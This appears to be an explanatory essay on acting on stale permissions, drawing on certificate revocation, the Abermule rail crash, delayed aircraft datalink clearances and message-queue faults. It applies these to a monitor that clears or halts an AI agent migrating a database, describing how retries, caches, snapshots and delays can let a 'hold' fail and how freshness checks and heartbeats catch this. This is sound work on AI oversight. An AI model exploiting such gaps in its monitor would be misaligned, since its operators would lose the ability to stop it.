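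Another approach is to send browsers a list of revoked certificates in advance. An attacker then has to block every update from the moment of revocation, not just one query during the attack. Google has done this for Chrome since 2012, but its list includes only about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Mozilla compresses the full set, so Firefox now downloads an average of 300 kB a day and updates its list every 12 hours.

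### Certificates that expire sooner

The industry is also reducing its reliance on revocation. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates from 398 days to 47. No member voted against, and five issuers abstained. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argued that revocation requires several parties to act and often does not happen on time, while browsers enforce expiry dates reliably. It also argued that a certificate records what was true when the issuer signed it, and becomes less trustworthy with age.

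The first cut is already in force, and Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the dates of the others. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, is moving somewhat ahead of the industry limit, according to Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*:

| New certificates from | Industry maximum | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
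| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

A thief with a stolen key could still use a 47-day certificate for more than six weeks if revocation failed. Much shorter certificates exist, but websites have to choose them. McPherrin (2026) announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that any Let's Encrypt user could request a certificate valid for 160 hours, just over six days. Ristić explains in *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* that certificates lasting no more than seven days carry no revocation information. If a key is stolen, the owner has to stop renewing the certificate and wait for it to expire.

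Let's Encrypt has no plan to make these certificates the default. *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* stated in July 2026 that the vast majority of Let's Encrypt certificates still lasted 90 days. So for most websites, shorter lifetimes limit the damage from a failed revocation but do not yet replace revocation.

### From "allowed until revoked" to "allowed until not renewed"

Revoking a permission works only if the issuer's message gets through. If the permission expires unless renewed, the issuer can withdraw it by sending nothing, and a broken channel has the same effect. A designer can therefore often make design B safer by replacing "allowed until revoked" with "allowed only while renewed". This turns design B into design C, in which the agent stops even if a "hold" gets lost.

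The conversion only works if each renewal is based on a new observation. The CA/Browser Forum's ballot also limits how long an issuer may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls a web address. Without that limit, an issuer could keep giving new certificates to somebody who had sold the address months ago. The limit falls from 398 days to 10, and Let's Encrypt plans to go from 30 days to 7 hours by 2028. The monitor in the database migration has the same weakness if it renews a 30-second permission but tests the backup only once a minute, because every other renewal would then repeat an old result under a new date.

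The conversion also has to cover every link. On the Cambrian line, the link from the radio block centre to the trains was already well designed, because the speed limit travelled inside the movement authority. If a train lost the message, it lost the permission along with the limit. The failure happened one step earlier, where the radio block centre could not distinguish an empty list of restrictions from a missing one. A safer radio block centre would issue no movement authorities after a restart until it had received a complete list, which could be empty.

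### What renewal costs

A monitor that renews permissions has to send messages regularly, even when nothing has changed. The migration's monitor sent three messages on the afternoon of the failed backup. If permissions lasted 30 seconds, it would have to send each agent at least 2,880 messages a day.

For certificates, the comparison may well favour renewal. Let's Encrypt's *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025) reports that the service handled about 340 billion status queries a month at its peak. Browsers sent these queries as people visited websites, whereas the number of renewals depends on the number of certificates.

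The more serious problem is that an expired permission stops work whether or not anything is wrong. Let's Encrypt suggests renewing a certificate about two thirds of the way through its life. On that schedule, a website with a 90-day certificate renews about six times a year and has 30 days to fix a failed renewal. With a 160-hour certificate, it renews about 82 times a year and has 53 hours to fix a failure. Let's Encrypt therefore recommends automatic renewal, with an alert if a renewal doesn't happen.

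Expiry is a form of hard-fail, which browser makers had rejected for status queries. It is easier to tolerate because a website can renew its certificate in advance and try again if the first attempt fails, whereas a status query has to succeed while the visitor is waiting. If an issuer's servers go down for an hour, a website with 53 hours left before its certificate expires is unaffected, but hard-fail queries would block its visitors almost immediately.

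An agent with 30-second permissions tolerates only much shorter interruptions. If its monitor renews them every 20 seconds, an interruption of just over 10 seconds can stop the work.

### Restrictions that need storage and read-back

Renewal works well for conditions that change often and are easy to check, but poorly for standing limits. The restriction near Llanaber had been in force since 2014. To convert it to a renewed permission, the railway would have had to make 30 km/h the default and keep renewing permission to go faster. If that default covered the whole line, every server failure would slow every train to 30 km/h. If it covered only the approach to the crossing, some part of the system would have to store the crossing's location, which amounts to storing the restriction.

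Giving the restriction an expiry time instead would make matters worse, because the restriction would lapse whenever the channel failed to deliver a renewal. People can also get a fixed end time wrong. The limit near Swansea ran until 18:00, but one of the drivers who exceeded it thought it had ended at noon.

Long-term bans are also hard to convert into permissions. "Never change the payroll tables" is one short rule, but the equivalent permissions would have to list everything else the agent may do. A monitor that enforces a permanent ban by refusing to renew an agent's permissions also has to keep a record of the ban. If it loses that record in a restart, it may start renewing them again.

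Restrictions like these need *durable storage*, meaning memory that survives restarts and power cuts, preferably in the component that enforces them. The Cambrian line's permanent speed limits survived the restart because they were in durable storage. Industry standards normally limit temporary restrictions to six months, but Network Rail had kept the seven in place for longer while it planned to close or upgrade the crossings. If it had made them permanent, the restart would not have erased them. Durable storage is particularly important for an AI agent, because a language model can lose an instruction from its context during a long task.

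Storage can fail too, so somebody needs to read back the restrictions by comparing what the enforcing component holds with what it should hold. The signallers' check was meant to do this, but it relied on the server it was supposed to verify. Following the incident, staff at Machynlleth at first entered every restriction by hand after a restart and ran a test train. They now trigger a second restart, check that the restrictions have loaded and confirm this with a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also check every day that the trains are receiving the restrictions.

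In the migration, the company could enforce the payroll ban through the database's access settings and have a separate program check those settings every day and after each restart. Asking the agent whether it remembers the ban would be much less reliable, because the agent might answer correctly even though the database would still execute the forbidden command.

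## Two cases in which an old permission was acted on

In 1921, on the inland part of the Cambrian network in Wales, a train crew set off with a genuine permission they had already used and collided with an express. In 2017, the crew of an aircraft over the Pacific climbed on a genuine clearance that a controller had sent to the aircraft's previous flight. On the Cambrian Coast line that year, by contrast, trains ran too fast because a restriction had gone missing.

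### Abermule, January 1921

The railway through the village of Abermule had a single track, so trains running in opposite directions could pass each other only at certain stations. To prevent head-on collisions, the company used *tablets*, metal plates marked with the names of the stations at each end of a section of track. A driver could enter a section only with one of its tablets. The official inquiry report, the Ministry of Transport's *Cambrian Railways* (1921), explains how the system worked and how it failed.

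Each section had two electrically linked instruments, one at each end, which held the section's tablets. To send a train, staff at one end rang the other, where someone released a single tablet. The circuit then locked both instruments until that tablet went back into either of them, so two trains carrying the right tablets could not meet between stations. The line had used tablets since 1890, and the inspector wrote that people had considered the risk of an accident negligible as long as staff followed the instructions.

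At 11:52 on 26 January, Abermule's signalman, Jones, accepted a local train from Montgomery, the next station to the north-east. The train was due to wait at Abermule for an express from Newtown, to the south-west. At 11:56 Newtown asked to send the express. Jones had left the instrument room, so a 17-year-old porter, Rogers, released a tablet for it. Rogers told neither Jones nor the relief stationmaster, Lewis, and walked to the far end of the station to set the points.

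The local train arrived at 12:02. A 15-year-old booking clerk, Thompson, took the train's Montgomery–Abermule tablet, in its holder, and headed for the instrument room to put it back. On the way he met Lewis, who had been in the yard looking for a wagon. Thompson remembered saying, "Change this tablet, Frank, while I go and get the tickets." Lewis remembered hearing, "Take the tablet for the down train, he is going on." The inspector thought a slight hesitation in Thompson's speech might explain the misunderstanding.

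Lewis asked where the express was, and Thompson said it was about Moat Lane, a junction beyond Newtown. Thompson's answer was seven minutes out of date. Lewis concluded that the express was late and that the two trains would now pass at Newtown. He ran to the local train and, while the driver was oiling the engine, gave the holder to the fireman without looking at the tablet inside. Neither the driver nor the fireman read the tablet before they left, although the rules made the driver responsible for having the right one.

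The local train left at about 12:03 and hit the express a mile down the line at about 12:06. The collision killed 14 passengers and three train crew and injured 36 other people.

The tablet was genuine, and the electrical interlocking had worked. It had released one tablet for the Abermule–Newtown section, and the express was carrying it. The express's driver and fireman had both read it. The instrument at Abermule would have stayed locked if anybody there had tried to draw a second one. An indicator on the instrument showed that a tablet was out for a train from Newtown, but nobody looked at the indicator.

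In effect, the local train had received a replay of its old permission. The tablet had authorised the completed journey from Montgomery, but it stayed in use until somebody put it back in an instrument. Until then, it was in a holder, and anyone who didn't read the lettering could mistake it for the next section's tablet. Lewis and the fireman treated the handover as the permission and ignored the tablet's lettering.

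After the crash, the express's fireman searched the wreckage and found both tablets. Each was numbered 18, one for Newtown–Abermule and the other for Montgomery–Abermule, so checking only the number would not have caught the wrong tablet.

Other people had the information to stop the local train. Rogers had released the express's tablet a few minutes earlier. From the far end of the station he saw Lewis wave the local train away, assumed something had gone wrong with the express, and operated the lever that helped to clear the last signal. Jones knew the express had been running on time but did not find out where it was. When Thompson discovered the mistake, staff raised and lowered a signal to catch the crew's attention, but the train had probably passed it already.

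The Ministry of Transport's inspector assigned half the responsibility to the local train's crew. He traced the other half to a habit at the station of letting whoever was nearby handle the tablets, a job the rules reserved for qualified staff. A heavy workload was no excuse, because the timetable had only 22 train movements that day.

He also considered changes to the equipment. He rejected tablets in different colours because paint fades and gets dirty, and because crews might not remember which colour belonged to which section. He argued that no marking would help if neither the person handing over the tablet nor the person receiving it looked at it. He preferred to link the signals to the instruments, so that staff could not clear the signal into a section without first drawing a tablet for it. At Abermule the signal would then have stayed at danger, because the express already had the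 section's tablet. The driver would still have had to obey the signal, but the railway would no longer have depended on somebody reading the tablet.

### A clearance for the previous flight

Over the oceans, controllers and flight crews exchange many of their instructions as text messages, often by satellite, using a system called *controller–pilot datalink communications* (CPDLC). A controller might send a clearance to climb to a new height, and the crew would accept it and climb.

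According to OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews and operators, a fault on 12 September 2017 cut an aircraft's connection to the Iridium satellite network, so a controller's message did not reach it. On the aircraft's next flight, a reset restored the connection and the message arrived. OPSGROUP understood that the crew took it for a current instruction and climbed 1,000 feet, the vertical distance controllers often keep between aircraft on the same route.

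The Central Reporting Agency, which investigates datalink faults for airlines and air traffic services, examined what was very probably the same event. Its *FANS Problem Report Briefing* (2018) reported that 11 messages reached the aircraft up to six hours late, in a rapid burst after the crew reset a locked-up satellite unit. One was the climb clearance. The crew soon realised that the messages belonged to the previous flight and radioed the control centre in Oakland.

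In a second case, no equipment on the aircraft seems to have failed. The aircraft had two satellite systems, and just before it switched from Iridium to the other, Iridium received three messages for it. Iridium queued them and delivered all three when the aircraft switched back nearly 24 hours later, by which time it was operating a different flight. One was another climb clearance, but this crew suspected it was old and didn't follow it. The agency expected such switching to become more common as more aircraft carried two systems.

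Accounts of the first event differ on how old the clearance was. NBAA (2017), the American business aviation association, reported that the crew had acted on a clearance from nearly 24 hours earlier, but it may have confused the two cases. The Central Reporting Agency's figure of six hours is probably more reliable because it comes from the message log.

It is also unclear whether the crews could see when a message was sent. NBAA stated that pilots could see a time stamp on each message, but IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, warned in *Potential CPDLC Message Delivery Latency* (2017) that crews had no access to the time of transmission. Displays may have varied between aircraft, or some may have shown the time of arrival instead. IFALPA advised crews to query any change of height they had not requested, which is a sensible check when the age of a message is unknown.

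### The four-minute rule and the check on board

According to NBAA, Iridium's network met the US aviation authority's specifications and was set up to keep trying to deliver a message for up to 24 hours. Retrying for that long makes sense for a maintenance notice, but it also meant that the network could deliver a climb clearance long after the flight had landed.

Iridium fixed the problem by discarding old messages. Mumford (2017) reported in *Oceanic ATC's tell us their position on Iridium Satcom* that the network checks its queue every minute and doesn't deliver anything older than 4 minutes. A message just under the limit at one check can wait almost another minute for the next, which may be why the Central Reporting Agency gave the limit as five minutes. OPSGROUP reported that several control centres, including Auckland, Oakland and New York, had banned Iridium for datalink and lifted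 the bans after tests confirmed the repair.

The four-minute rule covers only Iridium's own queue. A message can also get stuck elsewhere between the controller and the aircraft, so the aircraft needs its own check. The Central Reporting Agency noted that an "undetected late or expired message" was a known hazard and that such a check was already the defined remedy, but it had not been in use in either case.

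The remedy is a *latency monitor*, a function in the aircraft's equipment that compares each message's time stamp with the current time to check how long the message took to arrive. The controller sends the crew a maximum delay in seconds, and the crew enters it. ICAO's *CPDLC Uplink Message Latency Monitor* (2018), guidance for the North Atlantic from the UN's aviation agency, describes two versions. Airbus aircraft reject a late message without showing it to the crew and send an error to the controller. Boeing aircraft display the message with a warning, and the crew must not act on it until the controller has clarified it. The Boeing version gives the crew more information, but it depends on them noticing the warning, much as the tablet depended on somebody reading it.

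New Zealand introduced the check in June 2018 with a limit of 300 seconds. Airways New Zealand's *Latency Monitor Implementation in NZZO FIR* (2022) reports that controllers sent 34,975 datalink messages to Airbus aircraft in the year to June 2022, and that the aircraft rejected about two a month. That is very roughly one in 1,500. On average, 5% of datalink traffic replied that it could not set the check, so controllers could not rely on it for every aircraft.

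Some rejections were mistakes. Airways New Zealand found two messages that Airbus aircraft had rejected after only 14 and 16 seconds, because of a software bug that affected messages sent before the hour and received after it. Central Reporting Agency's *Future Air Navigation System (FANS) Problem Report (PR) Briefing* (2026) describes a similar case. An Airbus A320 with a limit of 300 seconds received a message at 16 seconds past midnight. The controller had sent it 28 seconds earlier, before midnight, and the aircraft miscalculated its age and rejected it. Wrongly rejecting an order to descend out of another aircraft's way would be more serious than wrongly rejecting a permission to climb.

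Late delivery is still a problem in other parts of the network. The same briefing mentions several cases over the North Atlantic in which ARINC, a communications company, appeared to have spent too long trying to reach aircraft by ordinary radio before using a satellite. The agency had asked ARINC to investigate. Iridium's repair could not have prevented these delays, because they occurred outside Iridium's system.

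### Which checks would have caught them

Three simple checks could have stopped the receivers in these cases from acting on an old permission. The first is *binding*, where a permission names the place or task it applies to and the receiver checks that this matches its own situation. The second is an age limit, and the third is a rule that each permission works only once.

| Check | The tablet at Abermule | The clearance the crew followed in 2017 |
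|---|---|---|
| Binding to a section or flight | Yes. The tablet named the wrong section. | Yes, if the message had identified the flight and the aircraft had compared it with the current one. |
| Age limit | Probably not. The tablet was only about 11 minutes old. | Yes. The message was up to six hours old. |
| Single use | Yes, if surrendering the tablet had cancelled it. | No. Nobody had used the clearance before. |

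An age limit would have been hard to set at Abermule because the journey from Montgomery had taken nine minutes. A limit that allowed the train to arrive a few minutes late would also have let it leave again with the same tablet. A single-use rule would not have caught the clearance, because it arrived only once and a record of previous messages would have contained no earlier copy.

Binding would have worked in both cases if the permission had been specific enough. Airlines often use the same flight number every day, so a 24-hour-old clearance could reach an aircraft flying under the same number. The clearance would need to name the date as well. For the database migration, a "clear" should likewise name the backup that the monitor checked, because a permission that named only "the customer database" would still seem to apply the next day.

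The receiver also has to enforce the binding. The tablet at Abermule was already bound to its section by raised letters identifying it, but four people handled the tablet or stood beside it without reading the letters.

None of the three checks shows that the sender had the authority to give the permission. The Central Reporting Agency describes a crew over the North Atlantic who had manually connected to a company's datalink test service. They asked it for permission to climb from 40,000 to 43,000 feet, received a clearance and climbed. The clearance was new, unused and meant for that flight, but the test service had no authority over the airspace.

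### How ordinary software repeats and delays messages

The satellite network was working as its designers had intended, and nobody had attacked it. Engineers often build software to store and repeat messages so that fewer are lost. When the messages are permissions, storing and repeating them can make a channel more dangerous.

The database migration can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it uses design A, in which the last message stands. As before, the monitor sends "clear" at 14:00, "hold" when the backup fails at 14:20, and "clear" again at 14:50 after the repair.

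The simplest cause is a *retry*. The monitor resends any message that isn't acknowledged, but it cannot distinguish a lost message from a lost acknowledgement. Suppose the agent receives every message, but a fault blocks all its acknowledgements. The monitor retries each message after one minute, then after a further two, four, eight and sixteen minutes. The last retry of the first "clear" therefore goes out at 14:31, and the agent, which had stopped at 14:20, starts work again. It rewrites records without a backup for four minutes, until a retry of the "hold" stops it at 14:35.

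Aircraft also send duplicates. The Central Reporting Agency reports that in 2025 or early 2026, an aircraft with an unstable connection near Lord Howe Island sent the same position report two more times, although the first transmission had gone out without appreciable delay. Software bugs can produce many more copies. The agency's 2018 briefing lists a Boeing 767 that sent 73 copies of "WILCO", a crew's reply agreeing to follow an instruction. The fault occurred when a control centre ended its connection while the crew still had a message open.

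Many message queues offer *at-least-once delivery*. The queue keeps a message until the receiver confirms it has been processed, and delivers it again if no confirmation arrives in time. Suppose the agent's software saves the 14:00 "clear" and then crashes before confirming it. The software restarts in a few seconds and begins the migration from its saved copy. The queue waits 30 minutes for confirmation, then delivers the "clear" again at 14:30, although the monitor sent it only once. The duplicate replaces the 14:20 "hold", so the agent works for about twenty minutes without a healthy backup.

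The usual solution is to give each message an identifier and have the receiver discard any message it has already seen. But according to the Central Reporting Agency, some Boeing 777s acknowledged new messages and then discarded them, because an oversight in the protocol made the software treat them as duplicates. If the agent did this with a "hold", the monitor would receive an acknowledgement and have no reason to resend it, while the agent carried on working.

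A *store-and-forward* queue holds messages for a receiver that is switched off or out of reach, as Iridium's did. Suppose the monitor sends a "clear" on Monday at 17:55, just after the company has shut down the agent's server for the night, so the queue stores it. When the server starts again on Tuesday at 08:00, the company has given the agent a different database to migrate, which has no backup yet. Monday's "clear" arrives, and the agent begins the new migration. As with the aircraft, the message reached the intended receiver after the receiver's job had changed.

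Some messaging systems also keep the latest message for subscribers who join late. MQTT, a protocol common in sensors and other connected devices, offers this option as *retained messages*. It is useful in design A because a new agent would otherwise wait for the next change, which might be days away. But suppose the monitor sends "clear" at 14:00 and crashes at 14:10. The backup fails at 14:20, and nobody sends a "hold". At 14:30 the company adds a second agent to speed up the migration. The messaging server immediately gives the new agent the 14:00 "clear", and the agent starts work.

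The second agent has to count the message's age from when the monitor checked the backup, because the message spent half an hour in storage. If the agent measured only how long the message took to arrive from the messaging server, which might be a few milliseconds, it would find nothing wrong.

A *cache* stores recent answers so that a program doesn't have to fetch them again. It can return an outdated permission even to an agent that asks before every batch. Suppose the agent reads the monitor's status from a web page, and a server in between keeps each answer for ten minutes. The server stores "clear" at 14:19. The backup fails a minute later and the monitor changes the page to "hold", but the agent still receives "clear" every time it checks until 14:29.

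An old message can also reappear inside the receiver. The Central Reporting Agency described a fault in Boeing 777s that showed the crew a message from an earlier flight again, without the network delivering it a second time.

Restoring a server from a *snapshot*, a saved copy of its entire state, can have the same effect on the agent. Suppose the company takes a snapshot at 14:10, when the last message on record is "clear". The "hold" arrives at 14:20 and the agent stops. At 14:30 the server's disk fails, and an engineer restores the snapshot. The agent now has "clear" as its last message and no record of the "hold", so it resumes the migration.

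No message crossed the channel after 14:20, so checks that run when a message arrives would not have run. A list of messages already received wouldn't help either, because restoring the snapshot also restores the list as it stood at 14:10. The agent's software should discard any saved permission whenever it starts, then wait for the monitor to check the backup again and send a new permission.

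## What makes a message fresh

In most of the failures described so far, somebody acted on a message that was genuine but old. To refuse such a message, the receiver needs evidence of its age. A message is *fresh* if it reflects conditions no older than a stated limit. The limit depends on how quickly conditions change. A check of a backup disk might be good for a minute, while a check for people within reach of a robot arm might be good for only a fraction of a second.

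It is easy to confuse freshness with four other properties of a message:

- Authenticity: the message comes from the sender it names.
- Integrity: nobody has altered it on the way.
- Order: it comes after the last message the receiver accepted.
- Single use: nobody has acted on it before.

A message can have all four and still be out of date. Suppose the monitor in the database migration numbers its messages and adds a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. At 14:00 it signs "clear" no. 7, which gets stuck in the queue. At 14:20 the backup fails and the monitor sends "hold" no. 8, which the queue loses. At 14:25 the queue delivers no. 7.

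The signature is valid, so the message came from the monitor and nobody has changed it. Its number is higher than 6, the number of the last message the agent received, and the agent has never acted on this message before. An agent that checked only these properties would start rewriting records without a backup. The signature would still be valid a year later, because checking it involves only the message and the key, and neither would have changed.

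### An old key in a sealed packet

Computer scientists met this problem decades ago while designing ways for computers to prove their identity to each other. In 1978 Needham and Schroeder published protocols in which a trusted server gives two computers, A and B, a secret key for a conversation. The server encrypts B's copy in a packet, which A passes on to B. B can verify that the server made the packet, but not when.

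An intruder who recorded the packet and later obtained the key could resend the packet, and B would accept it. *Authentication Revisited* summarised the criticism that an intruder could use a stolen key this way to impersonate A "indefinitely". The key was like a stale permission because it was genuine and had been safe to rely on when the server issued it.

Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in key distribution protocols*, proposed adding the time. Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* sets out their version in three steps:

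1. A asks the server for a key to use with B.
2. The server sends A the key, the current time and an encrypted packet for B, which contains the same key, A's name and the same time.
3. A forwards the packet to B, which can reject it if the time is too far in the past.

The timestamp also made a two-step handshake between A and B unnecessary. The handshake and the timestamp are early versions of mechanisms that an AI agent could use to check whether a "clear" is fresh.

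### Timestamps

With a timestamp, the monitor writes the time of its reading into the message before signing it. The agent compares this time with its own clock.

Let *s* be the time in the message, *r* the time on the agent's clock when it checks, and *ε* the most by which the two clocks can differ. The monitor's clock then shows at most *r* + *ε* at the moment of the check, so

age ≤ *r* − *s* + *ε*

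Suppose the agent must not rely on a reading more than 10 seconds old, and the clocks differ by at most 2 seconds. A "clear" stamped 10:00:00 arrives when the agent's clock shows 10:00:07. The reading is at most 7 + 2 = 9 seconds old, so the agent can accept it. If the agent's clock showed 10:00:09 instead, the reading could be 11 seconds old, so the agent should refuse it, even though it might be only 7 seconds old.

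Some designs allow for clock error in the opposite direction, by raising the age limit. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes how a device can prove to another computer that it is in a trustworthy state. It recommends a limit large enough to cover the permitted difference between clocks, so that the receiver doesn't reject fresh evidence by mistake. In the migration, that would mean raising the limit from 10 seconds to 12, and the agent could then accept a reading that was really 14 seconds old. For a permissive message, subtracting the clock error from the limit is safer. There is a good case for putting no age limit on a "hold", because obeying an old one usually only wastes time.

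The agent also has to repeat the check when it acts, because a reading that was 9 seconds old on arrival is too old two seconds later. The IETF document makes the same point about a result that a computer checks once and then uses for the lifetime of a connection.

A timestamp is only as reliable as the clocks used to write and check it. If the agent's clock is an hour slow, a message sent an hour ago looks new. The agent can catch some of these errors by refusing any message stamped more than *ε* ahead of its own clock, since such a stamp means that at least one clock is wrong by more than the designers assumed. But the hour-old message still passes this test, because its timestamp matches the time on the slow clock.

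In *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces*, Neuman and Stubblebine (1993) noted that most authentication services in practical use, including Kerberos, relied on timestamps despite concerns about their security. They considered timestamps necessary for protocols in which a computer authenticates itself several times without making a new request each time. A monitor that broadcasts one "clear" to fifty agents has a similar reason to use timestamps, because they let it avoid a separate exchange with each agent.

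### Sequence numbers

Sequence numbers work without a clock. The monitor numbers its messages 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent accepts a message only if its number is higher than any it has accepted before. This catches repeated messages and old ones that arrive after newer ones. A gap in the numbers also reveals a lost message, but only once a later message gets through.

Sequence numbers cannot detect a delay that affects every message equally. Suppose congestion makes each message exactly ten minutes late. Messages 41, 42 and 43 arrive in order, with no gaps or repeats, and the agent accepts them all. If the backup fails at 14:20, the agent keeps working until the "hold" arrives at 14:30.

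A timer that measures the silence between messages doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the monitor sends a message every 20 seconds, and the agent stops if it hears nothing for a minute. If the delay jumps from zero to ten minutes, the agent stops, but once the late messages start arriving every 20 seconds, it resumes work on information that is ten minutes old. If the delay instead grows by one second with each message, the gaps are only 21 seconds long and the timer never goes off. After 600 messages, or three and a half hours, the agent is ten minutes behind without having stopped.

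### Challenge and response

In a challenge and response, the agent asks for a new message and uses only its own clock to limit the message's age:

1. The agent generates a random number, notes the time *t*₀ on its clock and sends the number to the monitor.
2. The monitor receives the number, tests the backup, and signs an answer that contains both the result and the number.
3. The agent receives the answer at *t*₁, checks the signature and confirms that the number is the one it sent.

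The monitor must have received the number before putting it in its answer. If it tested the backup after receiving the number, the whole test took place between *t*₀ and *t*₁, so the reading is at most *t*₁ − *t*₀ old when it arrives.

Suppose the agent sends its number at 14:00:00.0. The message takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the test takes 1.9 seconds, and the answer takes another 0.3 seconds to return, so the agent's clock shows 14:00:02.5 when the answer arrives. The agent cannot measure how the 2.5 seconds were divided, but the reading cannot be older than that. This limit would hold even if the monitor's clock were eleven minutes slow.

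If the limit is 10 seconds, the agent may use this answer to start a batch until 14:00:10.0, because the limit runs from when the agent sent the challenge, not from when the answer arrived.

An old answer doesn't help an intruder, because it contains a different random number. Engineers call such a number a *nonce*, short for "number used once". It has to be unpredictable as well as new, or someone could obtain an answer from the monitor in advance and deliver it after conditions had changed. The draft internet standard *Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) requires at least 64 bits of randomness and forbids reuse.

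In one of the draft's examples, a nonce is valid for 600 seconds, so an answer to it could have been ready for almost ten minutes by the time it arrives. That delay may be fine for issuing a certificate, but it would be far too long for a migration with a limit of 10 seconds.

Challenges require an extra trip across the network, and whoever sends them has to remember the outstanding ones. Tschofenig and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this by requesting many nonces and never using them, and recommend limits on how many can be outstanding and for how long. In the migration the agent creates its own nonces, so the main risk is probably overloading the monitor with challenges. Fifty agents that each ask before every batch could request far more backup tests than one monitor can run, which would tempt the monitor's designers to have it reply with a stored result.

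An agent that relies on asking also gets no warning if the backup fails just after an answer, so the monitor still needs to be able to send a "hold" without waiting for the next question.

### Measuring how late a message is

Computer scientists have also found ways to detect late messages without a separate challenge for each one. In *The Timed Asynchronous Distributed System Model*, Cristian and Fetzer (1999) described networks in which messages can get lost or arrive late, with no guaranteed maximum delay. They called a late delivery a "performance failure". Their model requires each clock to run at nearly the right speed, but the clocks don't have to show the same time.

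Their method uses ordinary traffic in both directions. The agent sends the monitor a message, receives one back, and times the round trip on its own clock. The second message cannot have taken longer than the whole round trip. If the monitor reports how long it waited before replying, the agent can subtract that wait.

Suppose the agent reports a finished batch at 14:00:00.0. The monitor sends a "clear" 8.0 seconds after receiving the report and includes this interval in the message. The "clear" arrives at 14:00:09.5 on the agent's clock. Both trips together took 9.5 − 8.0 = 1.5 seconds, so the "clear" spent at most 1.5 seconds in the network. The agent adds this to the reading's age when the monitor sent it to get the reading's maximum age on arrival.

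Errors in clock speed matter more when messages are far apart. A clock that gains a tenth of a millisecond every second is wrong by about 0.4 milliseconds after four seconds, but by 360 milliseconds after an hour. Cristian and Fetzer measured the clocks of four workstations for more than 70 days and found that the average drift stayed almost constant, so it is possible to correct for much of it.

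Cristian and Fetzer's *A Fail-Aware Datagram Service* (1999) describes a message service that calculates an upper limit on each message's delay when it arrives. The service labels the message "fast" if that limit is below a chosen bound and "slow" otherwise. One intended use was to detect outdated sensor readings in industrial control. The sender can also work out from its own clock when the receiver will stop relying on a message, which is useful for permissions with an expiry time. Cristian and Fetzer mention that a fully automated train control system used the service.

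A later system applied the approach to servers that pass messages from publishers to subscribers, much like the queue in the migration. *Fail-Aware Publish/Subscribe* reports that the system detected late messages across a wide-area network without changes to the messaging software. It also performed better and was safer than a version that relied on NTP, the usual internet protocol for setting computer clocks. This suggests that an agent behind a rented cloud queue could measure delays too, as long as the monitor cooperates.

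### Which errors each measure detects

OPC UA Safety, the industrial protocol described earlier, combines several measures because none of them covers every error. OPC Foundation's *Safety measures* shows which measure applies to which error:

| Error | Sequence number | Timeout with receipt | Sender's identifiers | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | | | | Yes |
| Unintended repetition | Yes | Yes | | |
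| Incorrect sequence | Yes | | | |
| Loss | Yes | Yes | | |
| Unacceptable delay | | Yes | | |
| Insertion | Yes | | | |
| Masquerade | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Addressing | | | Yes | |

The sequence number helps against five of the eight errors, more than any other measure, but only the timeout helps against delay. A designer who left out the timeout because the sequence number already dealt with repetition and loss would have no protection against a late "clear".

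The timeout works with a receipt, a reply that lets the receiver confirm that the other end is responding to it. The combination is closer to a challenge and response than to a timer that restarts whenever a message arrives. If a message fails a check and errors are still rare enough, the receiver repeats its request.

For an AI agent, the corresponding comparison looks like this:

| Situation | Timestamp | Sequence number | Challenge and response |
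|---|---|---|---|
| An old "clear" arrives again within the age limit | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| An old "clear" arrives again after the age limit | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Every message is ten minutes late | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
| The agent's clock is an hour slow | Can accept an hour-old message | No effect | No effect |
| The monitor reports an old reading as new | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

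The table assumes that the agent remembers the highest number it has accepted and uses each random number only once. None of the three mechanisms shows that the sender still has authority over the agent. Epoch numbers serve that purpose.

### A fresh message about an old observation

All three mechanisms fail in the last row because they check the message, while the agent needs to know about the backup. A monitor can receive a challenge, look up a result it stored 50 seconds earlier, and sign an answer immediately. If the answer arrives 1.2 seconds after the agent sent the challenge, the message is at most 1.2 seconds old, but the reading could be more than 51 seconds old.

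The IETF document handles this by separating the time when a device generated a value from the time when it put the value into a message. Call these *v* and *m*, both on the monitor's clock. The agent can then use a corrected limit:

age of the reading ≤ (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*m* − *v*)

In the example, this gives 1.2 + 50 = 51.2 seconds. The clocks still do not have to agree, because each difference is measured on a single clock. But the agent relies on the monitor to report *m* − *v* correctly, and a monitor that treats a stored result as new would report zero.

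The monitor may have no record of how old its value is. If it reads the state of the backup from a status page that another program updates every five minutes, it can record when it read the page but not necessarily when the other program tested the backup. The IETF document allows for a value that existed before the device received it, and in that case counts its age from when the device recorded it. A company that wants a true limit on age therefore has to trace the reading back to the component that examined the disk.

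A monitor can also keep sending messages after its checks have stopped. Programmers often put *heartbeats*, regular messages showing that a program is running, in a separate thread so that a long task doesn't delay them. If the main loop hangs, the heartbeats still continue. On the Cambrian line, two threads of the restrictions server kept confirming their links after the third had stopped.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect this. The protocol, a first draft that no standards body has endorsed, lets AI agents report their condition to a central status server. Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat. If the server receives nothing for 2.5 times that interval, it marks the agent as unreachable. For an agent with a 10-second interval, this happens after 25 seconds.

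The draft recommends detecting a stuck agent by sending heartbeats from the main work loop and including a *progress counter*. The agent increases the counter whenever it completes a step, such as a tool call. If the agent has work in progress but the counter hasn't risen for a declared time, the server marks the agent as "stalled", even if heartbeats are still arriving. A task waiting for human approval doesn't count as stalled. The progress rules are optional in this draft.

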